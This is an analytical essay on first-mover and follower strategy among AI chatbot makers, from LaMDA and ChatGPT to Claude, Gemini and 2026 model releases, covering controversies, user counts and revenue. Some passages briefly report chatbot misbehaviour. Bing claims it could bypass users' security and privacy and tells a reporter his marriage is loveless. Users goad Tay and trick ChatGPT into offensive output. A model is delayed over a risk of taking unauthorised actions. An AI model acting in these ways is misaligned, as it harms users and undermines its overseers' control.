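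Brin's account is more credible because he was criticising his own company. But The New York Times reported that he and his co-founder, Larry Page, had left the running of Google to others for years before ChatGPT launched. He may therefore have known little about particular decisions on LaMDA. In the same talk, he also warned against launching too early, saying he had tried to sell Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, before the product was polished or cheap enough.

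Explanations based on reputation and product quality together fit the record best. Google's chatbot had real faults, and the company judged them by what people would tolerate from Google. Its advertising business and a failure to see the chatbot's value probably made it less eager to fix them quickly. None of the accounts gives a good way to measure how much each reason contributed.

### Did Google want a rival to go first?

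Of the four explanations, only reputational risk gives Google a reason to welcome a rival's launch. If Google was protecting its advertising, it would not have wanted anyone to release a chatbot. If LaMDA wasn't good enough, a rival's release would not have improved LaMDA, except by showing Google what to fix. If executives did not see the value of a chatbot, they probably gave little thought to who would launch one first.

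The best evidence that Google benefited from following is Pichai's remark in October 2025, quoted by NDTV, that he was excited when ChatGPT appeared "because I knew the window had shifted". He may have meant that people would now forgive a chatbot's mistakes, so Google could release a product it had previously thought too risky. Or he may have meant only that demand for chatbots had arrived, since he went on to say that Google had been building the technology for a long time. Either way, he was describing an opportunity he noticed after the launch, and he did not say that Google had been waiting for it.

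Pichai has also defended arriving late in general. In February 2023 he wrote to employees that some of Google's most successful products were not first to market but earned users' trust over time. In Bloomberg News' *Google’s Sundar Pichai Lays Out His AI Roadmap* (2024), he noted that Google was not the first company to offer search or email. These are reasonable arguments for following, but he made them when Google was already behind and had no other choice.

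Some evidence suggests that Google did not plan to let a rival launch first. If Lemoine is right about May 2022, Google nearly launched before OpenAI and stopped because of a dispute among its own staff. Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched a few months later, which implies that its schedule did not depend on a rival. Google would also have had less need to declare a code red after OpenAI's launch if it had been hoping for another company to go first.

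A document from before November 2022 in which executives discussed letting OpenAI or another company test the public's reaction would be good evidence of a plan to let a rival launch first. Pichai, Brin and Suleyman describe no such discussion in these accounts, only a company unwilling to go first, which is a weaker claim. In the earlier worked example, an incumbent with enough to lose holds back whatever its rival does, so Google's caution cannot show whether it expected a rival to launch, let alone wanted one to.

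## The chatbot controversies of 2022 and 2023, and what followers gained from them

A company can benefit from following even if it never planned to. The fourth premise of the argument for waiting is that a follower learns from the launcher's failures and looks better by comparison. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each showed the public a chatbot that embarrassed its maker. Each episode is a chance to check the premise by asking what failed, whom people blamed, which rival had a product ready, what that rival did differently and whether anyone measured a gain.

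Most embarrassments of this kind are short-lived. *RealHarm* (2025) collects publicly reported failures of products built on language models, and almost 90% damaged the reputation of the company running the product. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and the company often took the product offline. The share is probably lower among failures in general, because the collection includes only those that somebody thought worth reporting.

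### Tay and the lesson rivals drew from it

In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler, among other things. People still brought it up years later. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compared Meta's failure in November 2022 to "Microsoft's infamous racist chatbot". In *Google shares dive 8% after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, published the following February, Coulter and Bensinger (2023) used Tay to illustrate the risks of chatbots.

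No rival seems to have had a similar chatbot ready in 2016, so none could win customers by offering a better one. Rivals did get a warning, which worried some of Google's staff.

The warning probably didn't help Google much. Tay went wrong partly because it learned from the strangers it talked to. A company can avoid that fault by building a chatbot that doesn't learn from its conversations, so the fault was not a good reason to keep other kinds of chatbot private for years. Microsoft knew more than anyone about Tay's failure, yet in 2023 it put a chatbot in its search engine before Google did. A company that sees the headlines about a rival's failure but not the cause can easily become more cautious than the failure justifies.

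### Galactica, and ChatGPT two weeks later

On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. Users found that it also produced plausible falsehoods and some offensive text. Meta closed the demonstration on 17 November, but the model's code remained available to anyone, The Conversation noted.

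Critics blamed Meta, and some also blamed large technology companies in general. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* quotes MIT Technology Review, which accused Meta of "hubris" and said that "Big Tech has a blind spot" about the limits of language models. The second criticism applied to Google as much as to Meta, but not to OpenAI, which was still a small company. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the critics, complaining that people could no longer have some fun by "casually misusing" the model.

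OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 13 days after Meta's withdrawal. ChatGPT had the same fault, and users noticed quickly, but it still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. At first sight, this seems to fit the fourth premise, since one company launched and failed, and a rival with a similarly fallible product then succeeded.

However, there is no good evidence that OpenAI learned anything from Galactica or gained from the comparison. Thirteen days is very little time to change a model. OpenAI could have reworded its warnings in that time, but VentureBeat's account does not link those warnings to Galactica. The companies had also promised different things. Meta offered a tool for scientific work, in which one invented reference can discredit a whole paper, while OpenAI offered a program to talk to and told people that it would sometimes be wrong.

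Joelle Pineau, who then led AI research at Meta, also blamed expectations for the failure. She told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project that people had treated as a product, and that the gap between what they expected and what it could do "was too big". She also said that it invented facts less often than other models, because Meta had tuned it on scientific literature. She had an interest in defending the model, but if she was right, Galactica failed while a less accurate system succeeded. In that case, followers would have learned more from Galactica about how to describe a chatbot than about how to build one.

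Meta was the company that clearly learned from Galactica. Pineau said it had applied the lessons to its next models and had learned to publish a guide to responsible use with each release. When Meta released the language model Llama on 24 February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get access. LeCun explained the restriction by saying that after Galactica, "people threw vitriol at our face". A week later, someone posted a link to the model on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download it.

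A launcher that survives its failure learns the same lesson as its rivals, and in more detail, which weakens the argument for waiting. In the earlier worked example, most of the follower's extra gain from fixing a shared fault disappeared if the launcher could fix it just as fast.

### Errors that did not stop ChatGPT

Google's leaders could point to many of ChatGPT's mistakes. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked at Google, asked ChatGPT for his biography and found that it "got a bunch of things wrong". SiliconANGLE's *‘Salad shooter’* (2023) reports that he told a conference the program was like a kitchen gadget that shreds vegetables, because it mixed facts together indiscriminately. At the same conference, on 13 February 2023, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that Google had hesitated because "you don't want to put a system out" that produces false or toxic statements.

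A careful follower is supposed to benefit from this contrast, and Google was testing a chatbot that it could have sold on that basis. But the two men spoke less than a week after Google's chatbot had made a well-publicised mistake. SiliconANGLE also acknowledged that readers might discount criticism of OpenAI from people with ties to Google.

ChatGPT kept growing. VentureBeat reported that it had 100 million weekly users a year after its launch, a year that included the Italian ban. By May 2026 it had 1.11 billion monthly users, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*. In November 2026, Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026) reported OpenAI's own figure of 1.2 billion weekly users.

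ChatGPT might have grown faster without the controversies, so its growth does not prove that they did no harm. But in early 2023, a person who was tired of invented facts had no obvious alternative. Other chatbots also invented facts, and the most careful ones were not yet open to the public. To gain users from a rival's mistakes, a company needs an available product that is visibly better on the point that annoyed those users, and a company that is still waiting to launch does not have one.

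### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft unveiled its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023 and then opened it to a limited group of testers in more than 169 countries, some of whom began posting alarming conversations. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents, describes the chatbot claiming that it could get around people's security and privacy without their knowledge. The chatbot also told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, and added, "Your spouse and you don't love each other."

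The roundup attributes the fault to Bing and the remedy to Microsoft, although OpenAI had supplied the underlying technology. Releasing the technology under another company's name may have protected OpenAI from some of the blame.

Microsoft traced the problem to long conversations. *The new Bing & Edge*, its post about the first week of testing, said that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could lose track of what it was answering or take on the user's tone. On 17 February, Microsoft limited people to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. A few days later, it reported that many users wanted longer conversations back. It soon raised the limits to six and 60. It later raised them to 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

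The fault was not especially rare. Microsoft said when it imposed the limits that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That is about 25 questions and 25 answers, well past the point where trouble could start. A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would have included about ten that long, though not all of them would have turned hostile.

Microsoft said that its internal testing would not typically have found such conversations, so its testers probably did not talk to Bing the way the public did. The company had built a search tool and was surprised that people used it for "social entertainment", which a rival could learn from news reports.

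Google had a product nearly ready, and it opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 32 days after Microsoft set its limits. Google's announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), listed "capping the number of exchanges in a dialogue" among the safeguards. It did not mention Bing, and Google may have thought of the cap independently. But such a cap is unusual for a conversational product, and Google adopted it just after a competitor had publicly shown why it was needed, so the most natural explanation is that Google copied it. Google also had an easier task because it started with a limit, whereas Microsoft had to take long conversations away from people who were enjoying them.

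There is no sign that Bing's users left for a rival. After the first week, Microsoft reported that 71% of testers had given the new Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs up. About a month after the launch, Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge* announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. In May, Microsoft (2023) said that people had held more than half a billion chats in 90 days and that Bing's share of searches was growing. Microsoft chose which figures to publish, and the 100 million includes everyone who used the search engine, only about a million of whom were new users of the preview. The scandal may still have put some people off, but nobody has shown that it did or that Google gained from it.

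### Claude as the safer choice

Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, less than a month after Microsoft restricted Bing. Companies including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had already been using it in a private trial for several months. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude* (2023) that early customers found it "much less likely to produce harmful outputs".

At least some journalists drew the comparison Anthropic wanted. Inquirer Technology's *Anthropic AI Launches Claude To Rival ChatGPT* (2023) described how users could trick ChatGPT into giving offensive or dangerous answers, and suggested that Claude might be a safer choice for businesses. Anthropic could present itself as the careful company partly because people already knew what a less careful chatbot might do.

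It is less clear that this brought in customers. Anthropic's announcement quotes several customers, and most praise the quality of Claude's answers. Users of Quora's app liked Claude's conversation and storytelling. Juni Learning, an online tutoring company, found Claude's answers richer than its competitors'. Robin AI, which uses Claude to edit contracts, praised its grasp of legal language and said that it was closing more deals. Anthropic chose these quotations, and it would have had good reason to include customers saying they came because of what Bing or ChatGPT had done, if there were any.

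Claude also differed from its rivals in ways that did not depend on the order of release. Anthropic had designed it to avoid harmful answers and could have advertised that even if it had launched first, although the public might have taken longer to understand why it mattered.

### Bard's telescope and the $100 billion

Google had been able to study ChatGPT for ten weeks when it advertised Bard in February 2023. The advertisement, a short animation on Twitter, showed Bard answering a question about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries. One answer was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. In fact, the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, shortly before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

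Google failed to learn from the best-known fault of chatbots, inventing facts, even though anyone at the company could have checked the answer with a search. A Google spokesperson told Coulter and Bensinger that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which Google was "kicking off this week" with outside testers. So the company had advertised Bard's answers before that testing began. Google hurried because its rival had succeeded, and so lost much of the extra time to prepare that a follower is supposed to have.

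The mistake also brought Google blame for a product that the public could not yet use. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that staff complained about the mistake at a meeting in March, where Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Bard, reminded them that "Bard has not launched". He was right, but investors and reporters had not made that distinction. Keeping a chatbot private protects a company from blame only until the company starts to advertise what the chatbot can do.

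It is hard to establish how much of the $100 billion loss was due to the error, because several things happened within hours of one another. Coulter and Bensinger attributed the fall to the error, a disappointing presentation and worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023) explained the fall without mentioning the telescope. It reported that the shares slid during the presentation and quoted analysts at Evercore who had found "little incremental news" in the presentation.

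Alphabet's shares also kept falling after the error was widely known. They lost 7.7% on the Wednesday and fell by as much as another 5.1% on the Thursday, taking the total loss to about $170 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023). MarketBeat's *Did the market overreact to Google’s Bard AI presentation* puts the second day's loss at 4.4%, based on closing prices. Investors had learned nothing new about the telescope by then, but they were still considering whether Microsoft could take Google's search business.

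A rough calculation gives the same impression. Before the fall, investors valued Alphabet at about $1.3 trillion, or 4.6 times its 2022 revenue. At that ratio, a $100 billion loss in value corresponds to losing nearly $22 billion in annual revenue, or about 14% of what Google's search business took in. It is hard to believe that one wrong answer about astronomy would drive away that many customers, though a strong competitor might.

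The error therefore probably explains only a small part of the loss, and it may have mattered because it seemed to confirm a fear that investors already had. *RealHarm* reasonably lists the error as having "contributed to" the fall. Much of the $100 billion loss probably came from the company appearing to be behind, so people who attribute the whole sum to a chatbot's mistake probably overstate the reputational damage. If so, the fall is evidence against waiting to launch.

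Microsoft's demonstration of Bing that week also contained errors, but investors had not yet heard of them when the company's shares rose 4.2% on the day of the event. Fortune (2023) reported the errors on 15 February, a week later. The rise therefore does not show that investors forgave Microsoft's errors, or that they punish followers more harshly than launchers.

### Gemini's image generator in 2024

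Google had another year after Bard's error, which might be excused as the result of haste, but it still released an image tool that it had to withdraw within weeks. The tool let its chatbot, by then called Gemini, produce pictures on request. It produced racially diverse Nazis when asked for historical figures, and users complained that it would not show popes or medieval Vikings as white. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February 2024 that the company had paused the feature.

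Google was the follower here. Microsoft's customers had made more than 200 million pictures with Bing Image Creator by May 2023, so Google had at least nine months to watch the public use a rival's tool. The fault looks like an overcorrection. Image generators tend to reproduce the stereotypes in the pictures they learn from, and a developer that adjusts its product to show more variety can create the opposite problem. A follower that works hard to avoid the launcher's known mistake may therefore make a new one.

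Critics blamed Google's leaders as well as the company. The technology writer Ben Thompson called for Pichai to resign, according to *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Pichai told staff that the pictures were "completely unacceptable". Brin said that Google had "definitely messed up", mostly because it had not tested thoroughly. He also said that any company's language model would produce some strange things if people tested it deeply enough. If he was right, Google's rivals avoided similar criticism partly by luck, because users were testing Gemini that week.

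Alphabet lost about as much market value as it had after Bard's error. According to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, its shares fell 5.4% in the days after the pause, a loss of $96.9 billion, or about $86 billion after subtracting the Nasdaq index's 0.6% fall. The link to the failure is clearer than it was for Bard, because no disappointing presentation took place on the same day. Even so, Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* connected the fall to fears for Google's search business. It also quoted the analyst Ben Reitzes, who warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI", which would create an opening for competitors.

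That opening does not seem to have done Google much lasting harm. Gemini had 662 million monthly users by May 2026, up from 285 million a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*. Arriving late did not prevent a public failure for Google. If an incumbent recovers this easily, it also had less to fear from going first.

### Which benefits the record supports

Two benefits to followers are reasonably well documented. One is that they could adopt technical limits without first suffering the failure that made the limits necessary. Bard's cap on the length of conversations is the clearest example, though Google never said where it got the idea. This benefit was modest, since Microsoft designed and imposed its own cap within two weeks of unveiling the Bing chatbot.

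The public also came to expect less of chatbots. Pineau said that the fabrications that shocked people in Galactica would hardly have been news a year later. In February 2023, a wrong answer in an advertisement for Google's Bard was a scandal. Six weeks later, when Hsiao and Collins announced Bard's public release, they deliberately included an example of Bard getting a houseplant's scientific name wrong, to show readers what to expect. But lower expectations helped every company with a chatbot, including OpenAI, which had done the most to lower them. The public also did not come to accept every kind of mistake, as the reaction to Gemini's pictures showed.

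A reputation for care is a plausible benefit of launching later. Anthropic claimed such a reputation in March 2023 and got some favourable coverage, and businesses have reason to prefer a chatbot that is less likely to embarrass them. Showing that the benefit came from launching later would require evidence of customers who chose Claude because of what another company's chatbot had done, but the customers in Anthropic's announcement gave other reasons.

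OpenAI, Microsoft and Google reported growth for ChatGPT, Bing and Gemini after each product's controversy. None of these episodes supports the claim that users move to a rival because a product has failed in public.

Users did switch chatbots in 2026, but because of a company's conduct. That February, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, though *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) cautioned that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

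Claude's monthly users rose from 60 million in December 2025 to 245 million in May 2026, but Seema Shah of Sensor Tower, speaking to Business Standard, attributed this more to demand from professionals, researchers and developers than to any single event. ChatGPT also gained users over those five months. The episode shows that people will switch chatbots on principle when a good alternative is available. They had fewer alternatives in 2023, and a chatbot that invents facts may not offend them in the same way.

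In March 2023, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business said Google's caution "could prove to be prudent", citing the limits Microsoft had just placed on Bing. That was fair in the narrow sense that Google avoided having to restrict Bard after its release. As a prediction that Microsoft's troubles would benefit Google, it has not held up. Google got a useful safeguard and a more forgiving public from its rivals' launches, but no measured gain in users, and its caution did not prevent two expensive embarrassments of its own. The delay was prudent overall only if it did Google very little harm.

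## What waiting costs: users, revenue and position

ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot while Google was still keeping its own private, so Google probably lost something by waiting. The fifth premise of the argument for waiting is that such a loss is smaller than the benefit of letting a rival go first. This depends on how many early customers the first company to launch keeps once good alternatives exist.

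### Why early users might stay

People who use a chatbot show its maker what they want from it and where it goes wrong. The maker can use this data to train the next version and to test it on realistic conversations. But the kind of use may matter more than the amount, since requests for recipes do little to improve a tool for programmers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day that year, mostly from consumers, while Anthropic held 42% of the market for AI coding, but it names no source for these figures.

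Habit is another reason users stay with a chatbot. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, over time. ChatGPT also improved during that period, so habit may explain only part of the increase. A rival can get around the habit by adding its chatbot to a product people already use, as Google did with its search engine.

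A switching cost is what a customer must spend or give up to change supplier. A consumer can try a second chatbot for free, though it won't have the information they gave the first. Businesses also seem to switch easily. Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) finds from the payments of more than 70,000 American businesses that the heaviest spenders on AI buy from several suppliers at once. The Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that businesses that had signed or seen contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic told Ramp's economist the terms were not very restrictive.

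Switching costs may not stay low. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur agree that they are low now, but expect AI companies to raise them deliberately by building their products more deeply into customers' work. Launching late would then hurt a company more than it did in 2023.

ChatGPT also made OpenAI famous. By July 2026, 83% of people who used AI had tried ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). This recognition was probably worth more to OpenAI than it would have been to Google, which was already a household name. Recognition also does not protect a company from its own mistakes. ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025 after users reacted badly to a new model, GPT-5, and as competition increased.

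Launching first may help with recruitment, since researchers like to see people use their work. Google lost the two creators of LaMDA partly because the company would not release the model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* adds that a first mover can secure scarce researchers and hardware before rivals do. A rich follower can often get them later by paying more, as Google did when it rehired both men.

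### What happened to pioneers in other markets

*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988), a review of earlier research, identified three sources of first-mover advantage: a lead in technology, early control of scarce assets, and customers' switching costs. It also listed four advantages of entering later. A follower can free-ride on the pioneer's investment, wait until it is clearer what the technology can do and what customers want, and use a change in technology to enter the market. It may also benefit if an established pioneer is slow to adapt.

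Studies from that period typically found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) suspected that these studies had missed the pioneers that failed. Many also relied on companies to say whether they were pioneers, and in one widely used database 52% said they were. Golder and Tellis instead used old articles and books to work out who had sold each product first. They compared these pioneers with "early leaders", the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. The table gives their results for 36 kinds of product, from cameras to video games.

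| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling the product under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneer. For products introduced since the Second World War, the average gap was five years. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it.

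These results compare pioneers with early leaders, which by definition had already succeeded, and leave out followers that entered and failed. They seem to favour waiting, but a company that waits should not expect its chance of failure to be as low as 8%. The study also measures market share rather than profit, and a pioneer that eventually failed may have made good profits while it had no competition.

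It is also unclear whether ChatGPT was a pioneer or an early leader. Tay, Galactica and Character.AI all reached the public before it did. If they count as the same kind of product, ChatGPT was an early leader, and more than half of the early leaders in the study were still ahead decades later. If general-purpose chatbots are a separate category, ChatGPT was the pioneer, and pioneers in the study did much worse. Golder and Tellis acknowledge that any definition of a product category is somewhat arbitrary.

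Later research suggests that fast technological change is bad for pioneers. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants benefited from newer technology, and did worse where customers cared most about quality. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes a study of European mobile phone companies in which the pioneers of one network generation lost their advantage in market share and profit when the next generation arrived. AI companies replace their models several times a year, so a chatbot's early technical lead should be short-lived.

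*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* acknowledged that being first in AI might bring little or no advantage. It also suggested that AI development might be a race without a finish line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. In such a race, a company that misses one release can still lead with a later one.

### How far the followers caught up

ChatGPT still has more users than Gemini, the successor to Bard, but Gemini has grown faster since early 2025. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024 (ITHome, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026). The table compares OpenAI's later figures with Google's. Google's figures come from Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025) and, for August 2026, from TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*.

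| | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 500 million | 350 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | 450 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | 1 billion |

TVN24 points out that weekly and monthly figures are not directly comparable. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four. ChatGPT's lead is therefore larger than it looks in the table.

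Sensor Tower estimates that in May 2026 ChatGPT had 1.11 billion monthly users, Gemini had 662 million and Claude had 245 million. Google's own figure for Gemini in July was 950 million, so Sensor Tower and Google probably count users differently.

According to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT had about 63% of the combined users of ChatGPT and Gemini. In the earlier worked example, that share would be enough to stop identical firms from waiting, but an incumbent with more to lose would still wait. The comparison is rough because many people use both chatbots and a user is not worth the same to each company.

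Many consumers seem to have stayed with ChatGPT when a rival had a stronger model. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* called Anthropic's Fable 5 the best-performing model on the market in its July 2026 data. Yet ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users the following month and had gained another 200 million by early November, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). That gain is close to Claude's entire user base in May. But users may have stayed more because the leading models seem alike for tasks such as writing an email than out of loyalty.

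### Why a follower earns the most revenue

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 and released it more than three months after ChatGPT, but by mid-2026 Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI. In August 2025, OpenAI's annual revenue rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $13 billion and Anthropic's was just over $5 billion, Inc. Russia (2025) reported. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's rate was above $65 billion, and OpenAI's had passed $40 billion that month, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

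Anthropic relies more on business customers than OpenAI does. Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in October 2025, and about 40% of OpenAI's in mid-2026. If Anthropic's share has stayed the same, it was earning about $52 billion a year from businesses in July, against OpenAI's $16 billion, and about $13 billion from other customers, against OpenAI's $24 billion. So OpenAI still led in the consumer market that ChatGPT had opened, but Anthropic overtook it in total revenue by selling to companies.

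OpenAI also led among businesses until Anthropic first passed it in April 2026, when 34.4% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). Over the previous year, Anthropic's share had quadrupled while OpenAI's had barely changed. Ramp's data leans heavily towards American companies, but it is good evidence that launching first gave OpenAI little protection with business customers. Still, if Anthropic had not waited in 2022, it might have won more of the consumers who now use ChatGPT.

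If launching first would have won Google all of OpenAI's consumer revenue, waiting cost it about $24 billion a year, which is a rough upper limit on the loss. That is about 5% of Alphabet's revenue, which was $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026), or about $510 billion a year. It is also nearly a tenth of Google's annual search revenue, based on the $63.35 billion that Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026) reported for the same quarter. On this estimate, waiting was worthwhile only if an early chatbot would have cost Google about a tenth of its search revenue. That seems unlikely, because search revenue has kept growing since Bard and Gemini failed in public.

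A more modest estimate assumes that an early launch would have won Google a quarter of that $24 billion, and that computing would have consumed 55% of this revenue, the same share as at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Google would have gained about $2.7 billion a year, or 1% of its search revenue, and a fairly small loss of trust in search could have cancelled that out. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for Google only if launching first would have won it few of ChatGPT's users. Neither estimate includes what those users may be worth in the future.

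### Whether a poorer follower could have caught up

Google had the means to recover from a late start. It could offer Gemini through its search engine, it designed its own AI chips, and it had cash from advertising. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet invested $51.4 billion, mostly in data centres and AI chips, more than its business generated in cash. On 28 October Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, a model that topped an independent ranking, ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though only a small group of security specialists could use it.

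Google also profited from its rivals' success. In the second quarter of 2026 Alphabet recorded a gain of $99 billion on its investments in other companies, mainly from its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. It lost $8.7 billion on such investments in the next quarter, so the income is not steady. But an incumbent that owns part of a competitor loses less if that competitor gets ahead.

Anthropic had no such business in 2023, which makes it a better test of whether an ordinary follower can catch up. It caught up with outside funding, raising $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It also concentrated on programmers, and Claude Code, a programming tool it launched in 2025, was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year by October 2025.

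This fits the current advice of Marvin Lieberman, who co-wrote the 1988 review. He told UCLA Anderson Review that giant companies should probably be fast followers, ready to enter once a pioneer has paid to create the market. For small start-ups, he said, the only good option is to pioneer a market or at least a niche within it. Anthropic followed OpenAI into chatbots, but its greatest success came from a more specialised product.

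Other late entrants have had mixed results. Ramp found that fewer than 1% of American firms were paying Mistral, a French AI company, in September 2026. Ramp Economics Lab's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) puts SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at 6.3% in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, and credits it with an "immense compute advantage". Arriving late seems much less damaging for companies that can afford enormous amounts of computing power. These figures leave out start-ups that arrived late and closed, just as the early research on first movers left out failed pioneers.

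### What a delay of a few weeks cost in September 2026

OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The Standard reported that it soon accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracked, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. These figures compare only two models, and Anthropic sold others. But on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

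On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. But three people then told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum. One person said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Some investors were less worried, because they expected the lead to keep shifting between companies and because large customers take time to replace a supplier.

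Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 19 days after Astra. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators had tested the model, and it cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, described the release as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reported that OpenAI released two cheaper models of its own at about the same time. Thezvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too, which suggests Anthropic thought waiting alone would put it at a disadvantage.

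Ramp's figures show that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank only briefly. In August Anthropic's share of businesses was about 4.1 percentage points higher than OpenAI's. The gap narrowed to 3.2 points in September, as OpenAI gained customers faster, and widened to 4.2 in October. Anthropic's share rose throughout. But these figures count paying customers, so a business that moved most of its spending to Astra but kept a small Claude subscription would still count as an Anthropic customer.

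Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, with revenue rising 45% in the third quarter after growing nearly two and a half times in the second. Thezvi attributes this partly to Astra, but also to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's earlier models and concerns about how long it retained their data from Fable. Astra was on sale for just the last four weeks of the quarter, so it can explain only part of the slowdown.

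Later in September, OpenAI delayed a release of its own, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI was concerned that it would take unauthorised actions. The next day the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as advanced, followed instructions better and cost a fifth as much.

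The delay did not clearly hurt OpenAI. In October its share of businesses stayed at 40.6% while Anthropic's rose, but business spending on OpenAI's models grew by 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. The flat share could reflect the delay, the release of Opus 5.5 or neither. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

In September 2026, both companies already had customers and other models to sell them while a new one was late. Google had no chatbot on the market when ChatGPT appeared, so its delay gave people nearly four months to get used to a competitor's product.

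## Waiting on safety grounds until a rival has released

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, had trained an early version of Claude, but like Google it chose not to release its chatbot and let OpenAI launch first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason from Google's. He says Anthropic was trying not to start a race in which AI companies would hurry out powerful systems before making them safe.

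If he is right, Anthropic's decision falls outside the argument for waiting, which concerns how waiting benefits the company itself. But the two cases look much the same to outsiders, because in both a company keeps a working product private until a rival has launched.

### How to tell the motives apart

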